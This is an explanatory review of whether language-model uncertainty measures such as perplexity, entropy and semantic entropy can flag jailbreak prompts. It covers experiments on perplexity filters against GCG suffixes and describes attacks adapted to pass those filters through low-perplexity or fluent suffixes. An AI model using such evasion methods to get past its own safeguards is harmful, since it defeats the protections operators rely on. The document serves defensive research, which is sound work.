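# Is model uncertainty a useful signal that a request is dangerous?

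## Measures of uncertainty and why they might reveal danger

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and their developers train them to refuse requests for dangerous help. Some users bypass that training with carefully worded or machine-generated prompts. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several defences that use the model's own probabilities to flag an exchange if the request is improbable or if the model could easily have given a different answer. These defences are attractive because the probabilities already exist and nobody has to collect examples of each new attack. But "uncertainty" refers to several different quantities in this work, some describing the prompt and others the answer, and whether any of them is related to danger is a separate question.

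Models process text as tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long, though numbers and very common strings tend to have their own token (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the preceding text. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should fall on "Paris", with a little left for continuations such as "a" or "located". The software then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because of the random draws, the same prompt can produce different answers. A model can also compute these probabilities for text it didn't write, including the user's prompt, and prompt filters rely on this.

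Training data inevitably contains harmful information, so developers put a model through safety training before release (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*). Safety training uses example conversations and human ratings to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, usually with a short apology and a statement that it cannot help. A plain harmful request asks for the dangerous thing openly. A jailbreak is a prompt, written by a person or generated by a machine, that aims to make the model answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. A successful jailbreak produces harmful compliance, an answer that gives the harmful help. Hand-written jailbreaks use ordinary language and wrap the request in role-play or fiction. Others add an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search, to the request to prevent a refusal. Greedy coordinate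 gradient (GCG), a widely used search method from 2023, usually produces suffixes that look like gibberish. Other methods search for fluent suffixes, which read like ordinary text.

### Four measures of uncertainty

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, define it as the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens:

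perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as if each token had been drawn from ten equally likely options.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, their average is 1.04, and the perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.83. If the text instead ended in a random string, the last probability might be 0.0001. Its negative logarithm is 9.21, which would raise the average to 3.00 and the perplexity to 20.

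Averaging makes texts of different lengths comparable, since the product of the probabilities shrinks with every extra token, but it also dilutes the effect of an odd token. Adding 96 tokens as predictable as those in the first version lowers the perplexity of the whole from 20 to about 3.06, hardly above what it would be without the odd token. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by computing perplexity over short consecutive chunks, called windowed perplexity, and flagging the prompt if any chunk exceeds a threshold. A window that held only the four tokens would still have a perplexity of 20.

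What perplexity measures depends on which text it is computed for. In one of the early filters, Jain and colleagues compute the perplexity of the prompt, so a high value means the user's wording was unexpected. Shorinwa and colleagues refer to the perplexity of the model's answer, where a high value means that the answer consists of unlikely tokens.

Token entropy concerns one position in the answer, and it takes in every token the model might have produced there:

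H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

The sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. For example, suppose only two candidates matter for the first token of an answer, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. If the refusal token has 98% of the probability and the compliant token has 2%, the entropy is about 0.10 nats. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same entropy, because the formula doesn't take into account which token has which probability. An even split gives 0.69 nats, the maximum for two candidates.

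Researchers also use the word "entropy" for other quantities. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) average the negative log probabilities of the tokens the model produced, giving more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence. This measure is related to perplexity and is computed on the answer. It can differ from the spread of the distribution. If a random draw lands on the 2% token in the example above, the negative log probability is 3.91, while the entropy at that position is still 0.10. Shorinwa and colleagues list another variant, the highest entropy at any position in the answer.

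All of these token-level figures mix uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that a model may divide its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" when nothing of importance is in doubt. They proposed semantic entropy as a remedy. The method samples several answers to the same prompt, then groups the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model makes that judgement. The last step adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

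SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c

In their illustration, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The three answers mean different things, so the ordinary entropy and the semantic entropy are both 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the first two answers form one group with probability 0.9 and the semantic entropy falls to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues later added a version for models whose probabilities are unavailable, which estimates p(c) as the share of sampled answers in each group.

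Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings among a model's answers to one prompt. If ten runs of a borderline request give eight refusals and two compliant answers with the same content, the version based on counting the answers in each group gives 0.50. Ten refusals score zero if the grouping treats all refusals as one meaning. Ten compliant answers could score anywhere from zero to 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, because long sets of instructions that differ in their details may be put in separate groups. Grouping is difficult even for short answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service, for which some answers gave the year and others the exact date. The method counted these as different meanings and produced a high score, though the answers did not conflict.

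Whether such a score measures what the model knows depends on which kind of uncertainty it captures. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that no further training would remove, as with tomorrow's temperature, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy is the aleatoric part, calculated under one given model. Calculating the epistemic part requires averaging over the many models that the same training data could have produced, which is very hard to estimate when each has billions of parameters. Rubenbauer and colleagues nonetheless describe their score, which also comes from a single model, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues choose not to separate the two and make the more modest claim that a model that lacks a fact will often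 make up an arbitrary answer, which varies from run to run. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model may name different protein variants in different runs. High semantic entropy is therefore indirect evidence of a gap in knowledge, at least for questions with short factual answers.

Stated confidence is the simplest measure and has no formula. The model is asked how sure it is and replies with a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it beside measures that use the probability of the output or the stability of repeated answers. Of the four measures, only stated confidence is presented as a direct description of the model's knowledge, but it is also generated text, and the process that produced a wrong answer can also produce a high number. Shorinwa and colleagues give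 the example of a model that gets Antarctica's record low temperature wrong and then reports that it is "100% confident". Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, separate uncertainty from confidence for a related reason. They define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, which has no correct value to check it against, and confidence as a belief that a particular answer is right, which is mistaken if the answer is wrong.

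The measures also differ in the access a defender needs. Perplexity and token entropy require the model's probabilities, which only some commercial services provide. Stated confidence and the counting version of semantic entropy require only the text of the answers, though the counting version needs several answers for each prompt.

### Three reasons to expect a link with danger

Machine-generated attacks tend to look unlike anything in the training data. As Jain and colleagues observe, an automated search with no constraint on readability typically produces gibberish, and a model assigns gibberish a low probability, so the prompt should have high perplexity. This is the most straightforward argument for a link between uncertainty and danger, but also the narrowest, because it applies only to prompts that look unusual. A fluent suffix, a hand-written jailbreak or a plain harmful request need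 not have high perplexity.

A second argument is based on how jailbreaks are thought to work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a hypothesis from the 2023 paper *Jailbroken* that helpfulness and harmlessness are competing objectives in a trained model. A jailbreak gives the model more reason to be helpful, for instance by presenting a harmful request as an innocent educational question. If the two objectives are nearly balanced, the model should divide its probability between refusing and complying, which should raise both token entropy and semantic entropy.

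This prediction holds only near the balance point. A jailbreak that shifts 98% of the probability to compliance brings the entropy of the first token back down to 0.10, the same as for a firm refusal, so the most effective attacks could be among the hardest to notice. A jailbreak also doesn't have to set up a conflict. The same hypothesis has another branch, mismatched generalisation, in which safety training never covered a certain kind of request, so the model answers it as it would any other and entropy need not rise.

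Safety training teaches a model a few stock refusal phrases, so a plain harmful request should draw one of them with high probability, and uncertainty should be low. Rubenbauer and colleagues expect low uncertainty for harmless requests too, but higher uncertainty for jailbreaks, which push the model into sequences of tokens that were rare in its training. They expect no such rise in a model without special safety training. This reasoning is plausible, but they also write that training on human feedback implicitly teaches a model to assign high uncertainty to harmful queries, which would make plain harmful requests look like jailbreaks. The expectation about harmless requests is also doubtful, because a poem can begin with hundreds of good first words, so a harmless request for one should produce high token entropy. The argument therefore doesn't establish even whether harmful requests raise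 or lower uncertainty, and experiments on single answers are needed to show how confident refusals are in practice.

The objection to all three reasons is that probability measures how expected a text is, while danger depends on what the text would help someone do. A request for help with poisoning a relative can consist of common words in a common order, and a serial number, a line of Basque or a badly scanned recipe is improbable but harmless. For the model's answer, a theorem in Liang and colleagues shows that if two cases look identical at some stage of a model's computation but differ in the property of interest, no score that uses only that stage or later ones can recover the property. Likewise, no threshold on entropy can separate the two first tokens with an entropy of 0.10, one of which opens a refusal and the other harmful compliance. Checking which token has the 98% would work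 as a test for refusals, but it would not measure uncertainty.

A measure of uncertainty can detect danger only through something that happens to accompany it, such as odd wording or a divided answer. Experiments must show whether such features do accompany danger, and for which attacks.

### Four targets for a detector

Uncertainty measures come from research on wrong answers. Of the 159 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues, 146 test whether a measure predicts that an answer is correct. The survey's other targets, which do not include harm, are whether an answer is based on the documents supplied with the question; whether the question is ambiguous, unanswerable or unlike the training data; and whether a model's different signs of uncertainty agree. Researchers who use these measures for security therefore have to choose their own target, and they have chosen at least four, often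 without distinguishing between them.

A request may be called dangerous because its topic is harmful, because it is a jailbreak attempt, or because it is a jailbreak that succeeds. A harmful topic is a property of the request, whether the user asks plainly or uses a jailbreak. A jailbreak attempt is defined by how the user presents the request, regardless of the model's response, and the model refuses many of these attempts. To count successful jailbreaks, researchers must decide whether each answer amounts to harmful compliance. They do this by reading it, searching for refusal phrases, measuring its length (refusals are short) or using another model as a judge. Rubenbauer and colleagues make more of these distinctions than is common. They separate harmless prompts, openly harmful prompts and jailbreaks, and treat the jailbreaks that the model answers as the cases that matter.

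The remaining target, a deceptive answer, need not involve a dangerous request. A model might mislead someone about its own work or about an ordinary fact. The theoretical case for uncertainty measures is weakest here, because if training has made a falsehood habitual, the model will give it every time, with high probability on each token. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not address models that are confidently wrong because their training systematically produces misleading or dangerous behaviour.

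Which target an experiment tests depends on its comparison group. Jailbreaks differ from everyday questions in topic, wording, length and often the kind of answer they receive, so any of these could explain why jailbreaks score higher on some measure. Comparing jailbreaks with the same harmful requests in plain form holds the topic constant and shows the effect of the jailbreak technique. Comparing jailbreaks that worked with similar ones that failed comes closer to testing for harmful compliance itself. A harmless question in a jailbreak template is also a useful control, because a detector that flags it is responding to the template.

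### How researchers score detectors

Each measure produces a number, and a filter flags prompts whose number is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts flagged, called the false positive rate, matters a great deal because attacks are rare. If a service handles a million prompts, 100 of them jailbreaks, a filter that catches 90 of the jailbreaks and has a false positive rate of 1% will also flag 9,999 harmless prompts. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged prompts would then be a jailbreak.

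Studies often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 9, 5 and 3, and two harmless ones score 4 and 2, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, harmless prompts tend to score higher than harmful ones, so a filter that flags high scores would stop harmless prompts more readily.

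AUROC does not reflect how rare attacks are, and a detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a false positive rate too high for any service to tolerate. A good ranking also does not make the scores usable as probabilities. Liang and colleagues distinguish ranking from calibration, the agreement between a score and the actual frequency of what it predicts. A detector that gave every prompt the same score, equal to the overall share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish attacks from other prompts.

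All of these figures depend on which harmless prompts the test includes. Nearly any measure could separate a jailbreak from a question about the benefits of exercise, because the two have almost nothing in common. A hard negative is a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one in topic or form, such as a nurse's question about which dose of a painkiller is fatal, a novelist's setup for a role-play with a villain, or a string of random characters pasted in by a programmer. Such prompts can be improbable, and some may leave a model almost evenly split between answering and refusing. The detector treats both conditions as signs of an attack.

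## Experiments with perplexity filters on machine-generated suffixes

The inventors of GCG published their code in the summer of 2023, and by the end of that year three groups had tested whether perplexity filters, which use a language model's probabilities, could detect GCG's suffixes. The filters detected almost all suffixes from unmodified GCG. The researchers also tested the filters on plain harmful requests, hand-written jailbreaks and ordinary instructions, and those results show what they respond to.

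### Scoring prompts with GPT-2

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, computed the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The scoring model doesn't have to be the model under attack, so a filter like this can screen prompts for a commercial chatbot whose probabilities are private. They ran GCG against Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with seven billion parameters, for 67 harmful requests. This took 50 hours on one graphics processor and produced 1,407 prompts. Nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000. A small group scored below 18, but Alon and Kamfonas set these aside because they had not worked as attacks and still ended in the row of exclamation marks that the search starts from. All the others scored above 200.

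For comparison, they scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven datasets, including reading-comprehension questions, people's messages to GPT-4 and requests about Python code. Most proper English scored low, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores were common among single words and short phrases from the middle of a conversation, especially if they contained foreign words, mathematics, program code, misspellings or odd symbols. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", had no defined perplexity, though they make sense after the preceding messages. Later, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported the same problem with web addresses, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reported it with technical documentation and multilingual text.

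Alon and Kamfonas judged their detectors by the F2 score, which rewards catching attacks and penalises false positives less heavily than missed attacks:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of harmless prompts flagged. On test data, a perplexity threshold of 400 scored 83.3% and a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2%. A classifier that combined many small decision trees, trained on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens, scored 94.2%.

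Length helped because a GCG prompt contains a whole request plus a suffix, whereas many of the harmless prompts with extremely high perplexity were very short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test and missed 27 attacks in all. Given those counts, a score of 94.2% implies about one false positive among some 26,000 ordinary test prompts. The result is impressive but narrow, because the classifier had trained on GCG prompts from the same pool of 67 requests and on ordinary prompts from the same seven datasets. Alon and Kamfonas say that data closer to real use would have been better.

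The other 23 missed attacks were all the hand-written jailbreaks in the test. They came from a public collection of 79 prompts whose writers claimed to have broken GPT-4's safety training. Leaving them out raises the F2 score to 99.1%, but it excludes the kind of attack that requires no search code or graphics processor. Adjusting the threshold would not have fixed the filter, because the perplexity of these jailbreaks overlaps with that of harmless text. The blog post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* reproduces the experiment and shows that most of the 79 prompts have a perplexity between 20 and 60, while the questions in one of the harmless datasets mostly fall between 10 and 90. A perplexity filter still flagged none of the 3,000 records that *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examined.

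Alon and Kamfonas tested for jailbreak attempts, counting a prompt as an attack if it was meant to get past a model's safety training, whether or not it worked. They found a good test for one method of making such attempts.

### How averaging hides a suffix

Averaging can hide a whole suffix as well as a single odd token. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average negative log probability of 3 nats, followed by a suffix of 20 tokens averaging 9 nats. The average over all 200 tokens is (180 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 200, or 3.6 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 37. The ordinary part alone has a perplexity of about 20, and the suffix alone about 8,100. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would catch the suffix if it scored the suffix separately, but it would miss the whole prompt, whose perplexity is no higher than that of many harmless questions.

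The blog post attributes a pattern in Alon and Kamfonas's data to this effect. Among their GCG prompts, longer ones had lower perplexity, and the points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. The post reproduces the line with a simulation that draws a length and a perplexity for the request and for the suffix at random around fixed averages, without using any real attacks. The simulated request has about 14.5 tokens and a perplexity of 10, and the suffix has 28 tokens and a perplexity of 25,000. Averaging over both parts gives an overall perplexity of about 1,700. If the request had 1,000 tokens instead, the same suffix would raise the total only from 10 to about 12. The simulation assumes that the request hardly affects the probabilities of the suffix tokens, which the post describes as a big assumption. However, real GCG prompts up to almost 2,000 tokens long behaved in much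 the same way, and near 1,000 tokens, prompts with a suffix became hard to tell from prompts without one.

Alon and Kamfonas's attacks were short, so this weakness barely affected their results. It would matter when someone pastes a long document into a chatbot, or when a service adds pages of search results to each question. The obvious remedy is windowed perplexity, which scores the text in sections.

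### A threshold taken from harmful requests

Jain and colleagues tested both versions, using a ten-token window for the second. They used five open chatbots with about seven billion parameters each, and each chatbot computed the perplexity of its own prompts. The GCG suffixes were 20 tokens long, and the search had optimised them against two of the five chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco.

Jain and colleagues took their thresholds from AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests. They set the ordinary filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in the collection, and the windowed filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those requests. Every request in AdvBench therefore passes both filters. *HSF* (2024), a paper about a different defence, uses the same rule for the perplexity filter in its comparisons.

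With these thresholds, the windowed filter caught every GCG prompt. The ordinary filter missed 1% of them on one model and none on the others. Jain and colleagues then ran both filters on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions used to test how helpful a chatbot is.

| Model | GCG prompts that succeeded without a filter | Harmless instructions flagged, ordinary filter | Harmless instructions flagged, windowed filter |
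|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 70% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 12% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues round the averages to about one in ten and say that no service could reject so many legitimate requests. They suggest using the filter to choose which prompts get further treatment, such as having a second model paraphrase each flagged prompt before it reaches the chatbot. Paraphrasing usually destroys a suffix and still lets an innocent user get an answer. The false positive rates vary widely between models, probably in part because a single extreme request in AdvBench sets each threshold.

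Among prompts without suffixes, an average of 6.3% of harmless instructions had a higher perplexity than every harmful request in AdvBench. The filter therefore blocked some of these harmless prompts but none of the harmful ones.

The rule is sensible as long as the chatbot's safety training handles plain harmful requests, because the filter then only has to catch the strings that disable that training. But Guanaco failed to refuse 31% of plain harmful requests even without a suffix, and the filter did not block those. This count treated any reply without a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a failure to refuse.

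Detection also had little to do with whether an attack worked. On ChatGLM, the ordinary filter flagged 99% of the GCG prompts, though only 4% of them succeeded. An operator may well want to know about failed attacks, since they reveal who is trying, but a high score on ChatGLM meant that the prompt contained a strange string, and in most cases the model would have refused anyway.

Other researchers confirmed the main result. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for attacks and defences, tested Jain and colleagues' filter on stored GCG prompts and used another language model to judge the answers. Without the filter, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on Vicuna, 3% on Llama 2, 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, according to the benchmark's tables as reprinted in a thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). With the filter, the rates were 3%, 1%, 0% and 0%. The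 filter therefore made a large difference on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but few attacks succeeded on the other two models even without it. All of these prompts came from attacks on undefended models, so the search that produced them did not have to avoid strange text.

### Attacks that took the filter into account

A filter that stops an attacker who doesn't know about it may fail against one who does, so Jain and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. They added a perplexity term to the search to find suffixes that were both effective and low in perplexity, and tried several weights for the term on 100 AdvBench requests.

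The two aims conflicted. At a weight of 0.1, almost all the suffixes passed the ordinary filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. That was the largest weight at which the attack was usable. As the weight rose further, the success rate fell below that of the same requests with no suffix.

Suffix length also mattered. At the same weight, 20-token suffixes succeeded 32% of the time, and 17% passed the ten-token windowed filter. The corresponding rates were 52% and 32% for ten-token suffixes, and 34% and 27% for five-token suffixes. Jain and colleagues do not report the share of suffixes that both passed the filter and worked. If passing and working were independent, that share would be about 17% for ten-token suffixes. Effective suffixes are probably more often strange than fluent, in which case the true figure is lower.

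Even 17% would be a poor result for a defence if the attacker could try again with no extra computation, but Jain and colleagues argue that attacks on text need enough computation to change this judgement. An attack on an image classifier can adjust every pixel slightly and often satisfy several aims at once, whereas an attack on text has to replace whole tokens and test the result. GCG already needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Jain and colleagues allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations, as in the original GCG experiments. A filter that forces an attacker to use many times that number has some value even if it can be defeated.

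Their conclusion was about the search methods of 2023, which were not good at defeating even this simple defence. They wrote that this weakness "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." It did change quickly. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes adapted suffixes with a perplexity well below that of natural prompts. Alon and Kamfonas had also seen this possibility. They found a 2020 paper that used GPT-2 to keep attacks on grammar-analysis software fluent, and they conceded that their method would be irrelevant to attacks with the perplexity of human text.

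### Labelling individual tokens

Windows solve the averaging problem only roughly, because someone has to choose their size in advance. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, instead label every token as either ordinary text or part of a suffix. Their method compares two explanations for each token. Under the first, the token comes from normal language, and its probability is whatever GPT-2 gives it. Under the second, it is a random pick from all V printable tokens, with probability 1/V. Choosing the better explanation for each token separately works badly, because normal text contains the occasional rare word. Hu and colleagues therefore add a penalty, λ, for every place where the label changes. The method looks for the labelling with the lowest total cost:

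cost = Σ −ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over ordinary tokens + (number of suffix tokens) × ln V + λ × (number of label changes)

The full version has another constant, which makes the method more or less ready to label any token as suffix.

Suppose V is about 22,000, so that ln V is 10, and λ has its default value of 20. A rare surname in the middle of a sentence might have a loss of 14 nats as ordinary text. Labelling it as a suffix would reduce the loss by 4 nats but add a penalty of 40 for two label changes, so the surname stays ordinary. Now take 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, each with a loss of 12 nats as ordinary text. Labelling them all as a suffix reduces the total loss by 40 nats and adds a penalty of 20 for one label change, so the method marks the whole stretch. The method would miss a fluent suffix with a loss of 4 nats per token, because its tokens are far more probable as ordinary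 text than as random choices.

A second version of the method turns the costs into probabilities and gives the probability that a prompt contains no suffix. For a request to outline a plan to steal from a charity, this probability was 0.99997. For the same request with a GCG suffix, it was 9.8 × 10⁻²⁸. The first prompt does lack a suffix, but it is still a harmful request, so reading 0.99997 as the probability that it is safe would be badly misleading.

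Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 harmful requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without. Both versions classified every prompt correctly with each of eight scoring models, which ranged from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama 2 (13 billion). Finding the exact boundaries of the suffix was a little harder. With the default settings and the smallest model, the method labelled about 98% of the suffix tokens correctly, but about 11% of the tokens it labelled as suffix were part of the request. Larger models and tuned settings brought both error rates below 1%, but these are best-case figures because the tuning directly optimized the overlap between predicted and true suffixes.

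This is the best controlled of the three early experiments. The prompts in both groups ask for the same sort of harmful help, so the perfect score must come from the suffix rather than from differences in topic or harm. The false positive rate on everyday prompts is still unknown, because the comparison group contained no code, foreign languages or pasted data. The penalty for label changes keeps the filter from flagging a lone rare word, but it might still flag a long serial number or a page of error messages, since these are also unbroken runs of surprising tokens.

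### What makes a suffix surprising

The filter results leave open whether a high perplexity score means that the scoring model is uncertain. Looking at individual tokens helps to answer this. The blog post compares the surprisal of each token in GCG prompts (its negative log probability, which perplexity averages) with GPT-2's token entropy at the same position. In normal text the two rise and fall together, because tokens are harder to predict when many continuations are plausible. They diverge in the suffixes, where surprisal was roughly twice as high as in the requests but entropy was about the same. Some suffix tokens had very high surprisal at positions where GPT-2 had put most of its probability on a few other tokens.

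So GPT-2 was about as certain as usual about what would follow, but its predictions were repeatedly wrong. A perplexity filter detects these wrong predictions, which are little evidence of hesitation. They are even weaker evidence of hesitation over whether to refuse, since GPT-2 never answered the request in these experiments. The post proposes subtracting entropy from surprisal to get a clearer signal. The difference was slightly negative for most tokens in the requests and strongly positive in the suffixes, with little overlap. However, that comparison covers only the two halves of attack prompts. The method still needs to be tested on code and short fragments of conversation, which caused problems for the earlier filters.

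Harmless uses of the same search method show that the high perplexity comes from the search rather than from the harmfulness of the request. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find gibberish prompts that make a chatbot produce a chosen text. For 200 opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, including one about a retired footballer, the search succeeded 66% of the time on Vicuna-7B. These prompts also had high perplexity, although their entropy was lower than that of random strings, so they were not pure noise. A perplexity filter would presumably block the footballer prompt as readily as an attack.

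In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find gibberish prompts that lead a model to much the same continuations as ordinary prompts. For the two models whose training data they could check, most tokens in the gibberish prompts were rarer in that data than the tokens in the originals. They suggest that models have learned less about rare tokens, which may give these tokens more influence on the search. If so, high surprisal is a by-product of how GCG searches the vocabulary, whatever the prompt's purpose. That would also explain why the filters did so well in 2023, when the standard attack always produced high-surprisal text.

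### Two opposite rules in one product

Some maintained software still includes perplexity filters. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for a library of chatbot safeguards, describes two rules that use a larger version of GPT-2. One computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of a prompt separately and flags the prompt if either is too high. It catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. However, the threshold is the second-lowest score among those same 50 prompts, which guarantees that the rule catches 49 of them, so this figure doesn't measure how well it detects new attacks. NVIDIA warns that the rule is meant for English and will produce many more false positives on other languages and on code.

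The other rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags values above about 90. A prompt with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and is flagged, while one with a length of 200 and a perplexity of 2,000, more like a GCG attack, scores 0.1 and passes. The rule is aimed at a mixed set of jailbreaks, which tend to be long and fluent, and it catches 31% of them with a false positive rate of 7.4%. The same page states that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity, but under this rule lower perplexity raises the score of a prompt of a given length.

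## Experiments with attacks optimised to read fluently

Attack methods newer than GCG either optimise for readability as well as effect or have a language model write the whole prompt, so the resulting text has much lower perplexity. In tests from 2024 onwards, perplexity filters missed most of these attacks. Attackers could adapt even the gibberish attacks to a filter, with modest drawbacks. A detector published in 2026 does better against fluent suffixes, but much of its advantage comes from how it adds up small signals along a prompt.

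### The Purple Problem

Most tests of a defence need someone to judge which answers are harmful, so a failure can come from the defence or from the judgement. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* avoids this by artificially defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "purple". The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word and trained three open chatbots not to use it. The trained models avoided it on all 285 test questions. With a GCG suffix added, they avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

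The researchers then added Alon and Kamfonas's filter, which perfectly separated the prompts with suffixes from the ordinary questions and brought protection back to 100%. But once the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, the three models avoided the word in only 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of cases. Before any training, the same models had avoided it for 11% to 15% of ordinary questions, so the combined defences gave little or no protection against the adapted attack.

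Almost all the adapted prompts had a lower perplexity than any ordinary question in the test, so the filter's AUROC fell from 1 to nearly 0. An operator could respond by flagging unusually low perplexity, but an attacker could then aim for the middle of the ordinary range. The experiment used the perplexity of whole prompts, so it doesn't show how a windowed filter would have done.

A program that searched each answer for "purple" would have stopped all of these attacks, because it checks for exactly what the rule forbids. Perplexity is only a proxy for that check, and the paper attributes the failure to the difference between them. Real harm has no such simple test, which is why an easily computed proxy is tempting.

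### Newer attacks against the old filter

*SoK* (2025), a comparison of nine defences, tested the whole-prompt perplexity filter against nine kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B. The filter used Llama 2 to compute perplexity, and its threshold was the highest perplexity among 100 plain harmful requests. Jain and colleagues had used the same kind of rule.

The filter let through 62% of the GCG prompts and every prompt from the other eight attacks. Those eight included AutoDAN, which searches for readable text; TAP, which uses a language model to write the prompts; and a collection of hand-written jailbreaks. The result for GCG is much worse than in 2023, when Jain and colleagues' filter missed at most 1%. One possible reason is an outlier among the 100 requests used to set the threshold.

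A prompt can pass the filter and still fail as an attack. The model refused nearly all of the AutoDAN prompts, so only 2% produced harmful compliance, with or without the filter. The filter lowered GCG's success rate from 13% to 10%. Averaged over the nine attacks, the success rate was 23.7% without the filter and 23.9% with it, so the filter made practically no difference on this model.

The perplexity defence did have the lowest false positive rate of all the defences on 1,000 harmless requests that look toxic. This follows from the same weakness, since perplexity depends little on the topic of a request.

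### A fluency limit that does not depend on the model

Studies of fluent attacks are hard to compare because they tend to measure fluency with different language models, which assign different perplexities to the same text. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, proposed a common standard based on n-gram counts. They also objected to using a large model to measure fluency because it is slow, its score can't be traced back to a cause, and, as a neural network, it may itself be vulnerable to adversarial text.

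Their measure looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams. The probability of token b after token a is the number of times the pair occurs in a large body of text, divided by the number of times a occurs:

p(b | a) = count(a, b) / count(a)

Every pair's count starts at 1 so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, program code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. Computing a score takes only a table lookup, and anyone can see which pairs made the score high.

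A prompt passes if every run of eight consecutive tokens has a bigram perplexity below 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this limit so that 99.9% of natural text would pass. A run can contain a rare word and still pass, but it fails if all seven of its token pairs are very unlikely. If six pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and one has a probability of 1 in a million, the perplexity is about 373, and the run passes easily. If all seven have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity is 100,000 and the prompt fails.

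Boreiko and colleagues tried longer combinations, of up to six tokens, and found that they separated attacks from natural text less well than shorter ones. Ordinary writing contains many six-token sequences that don't appear even in an enormous collection of text, so a filter based on them needs a looser threshold.

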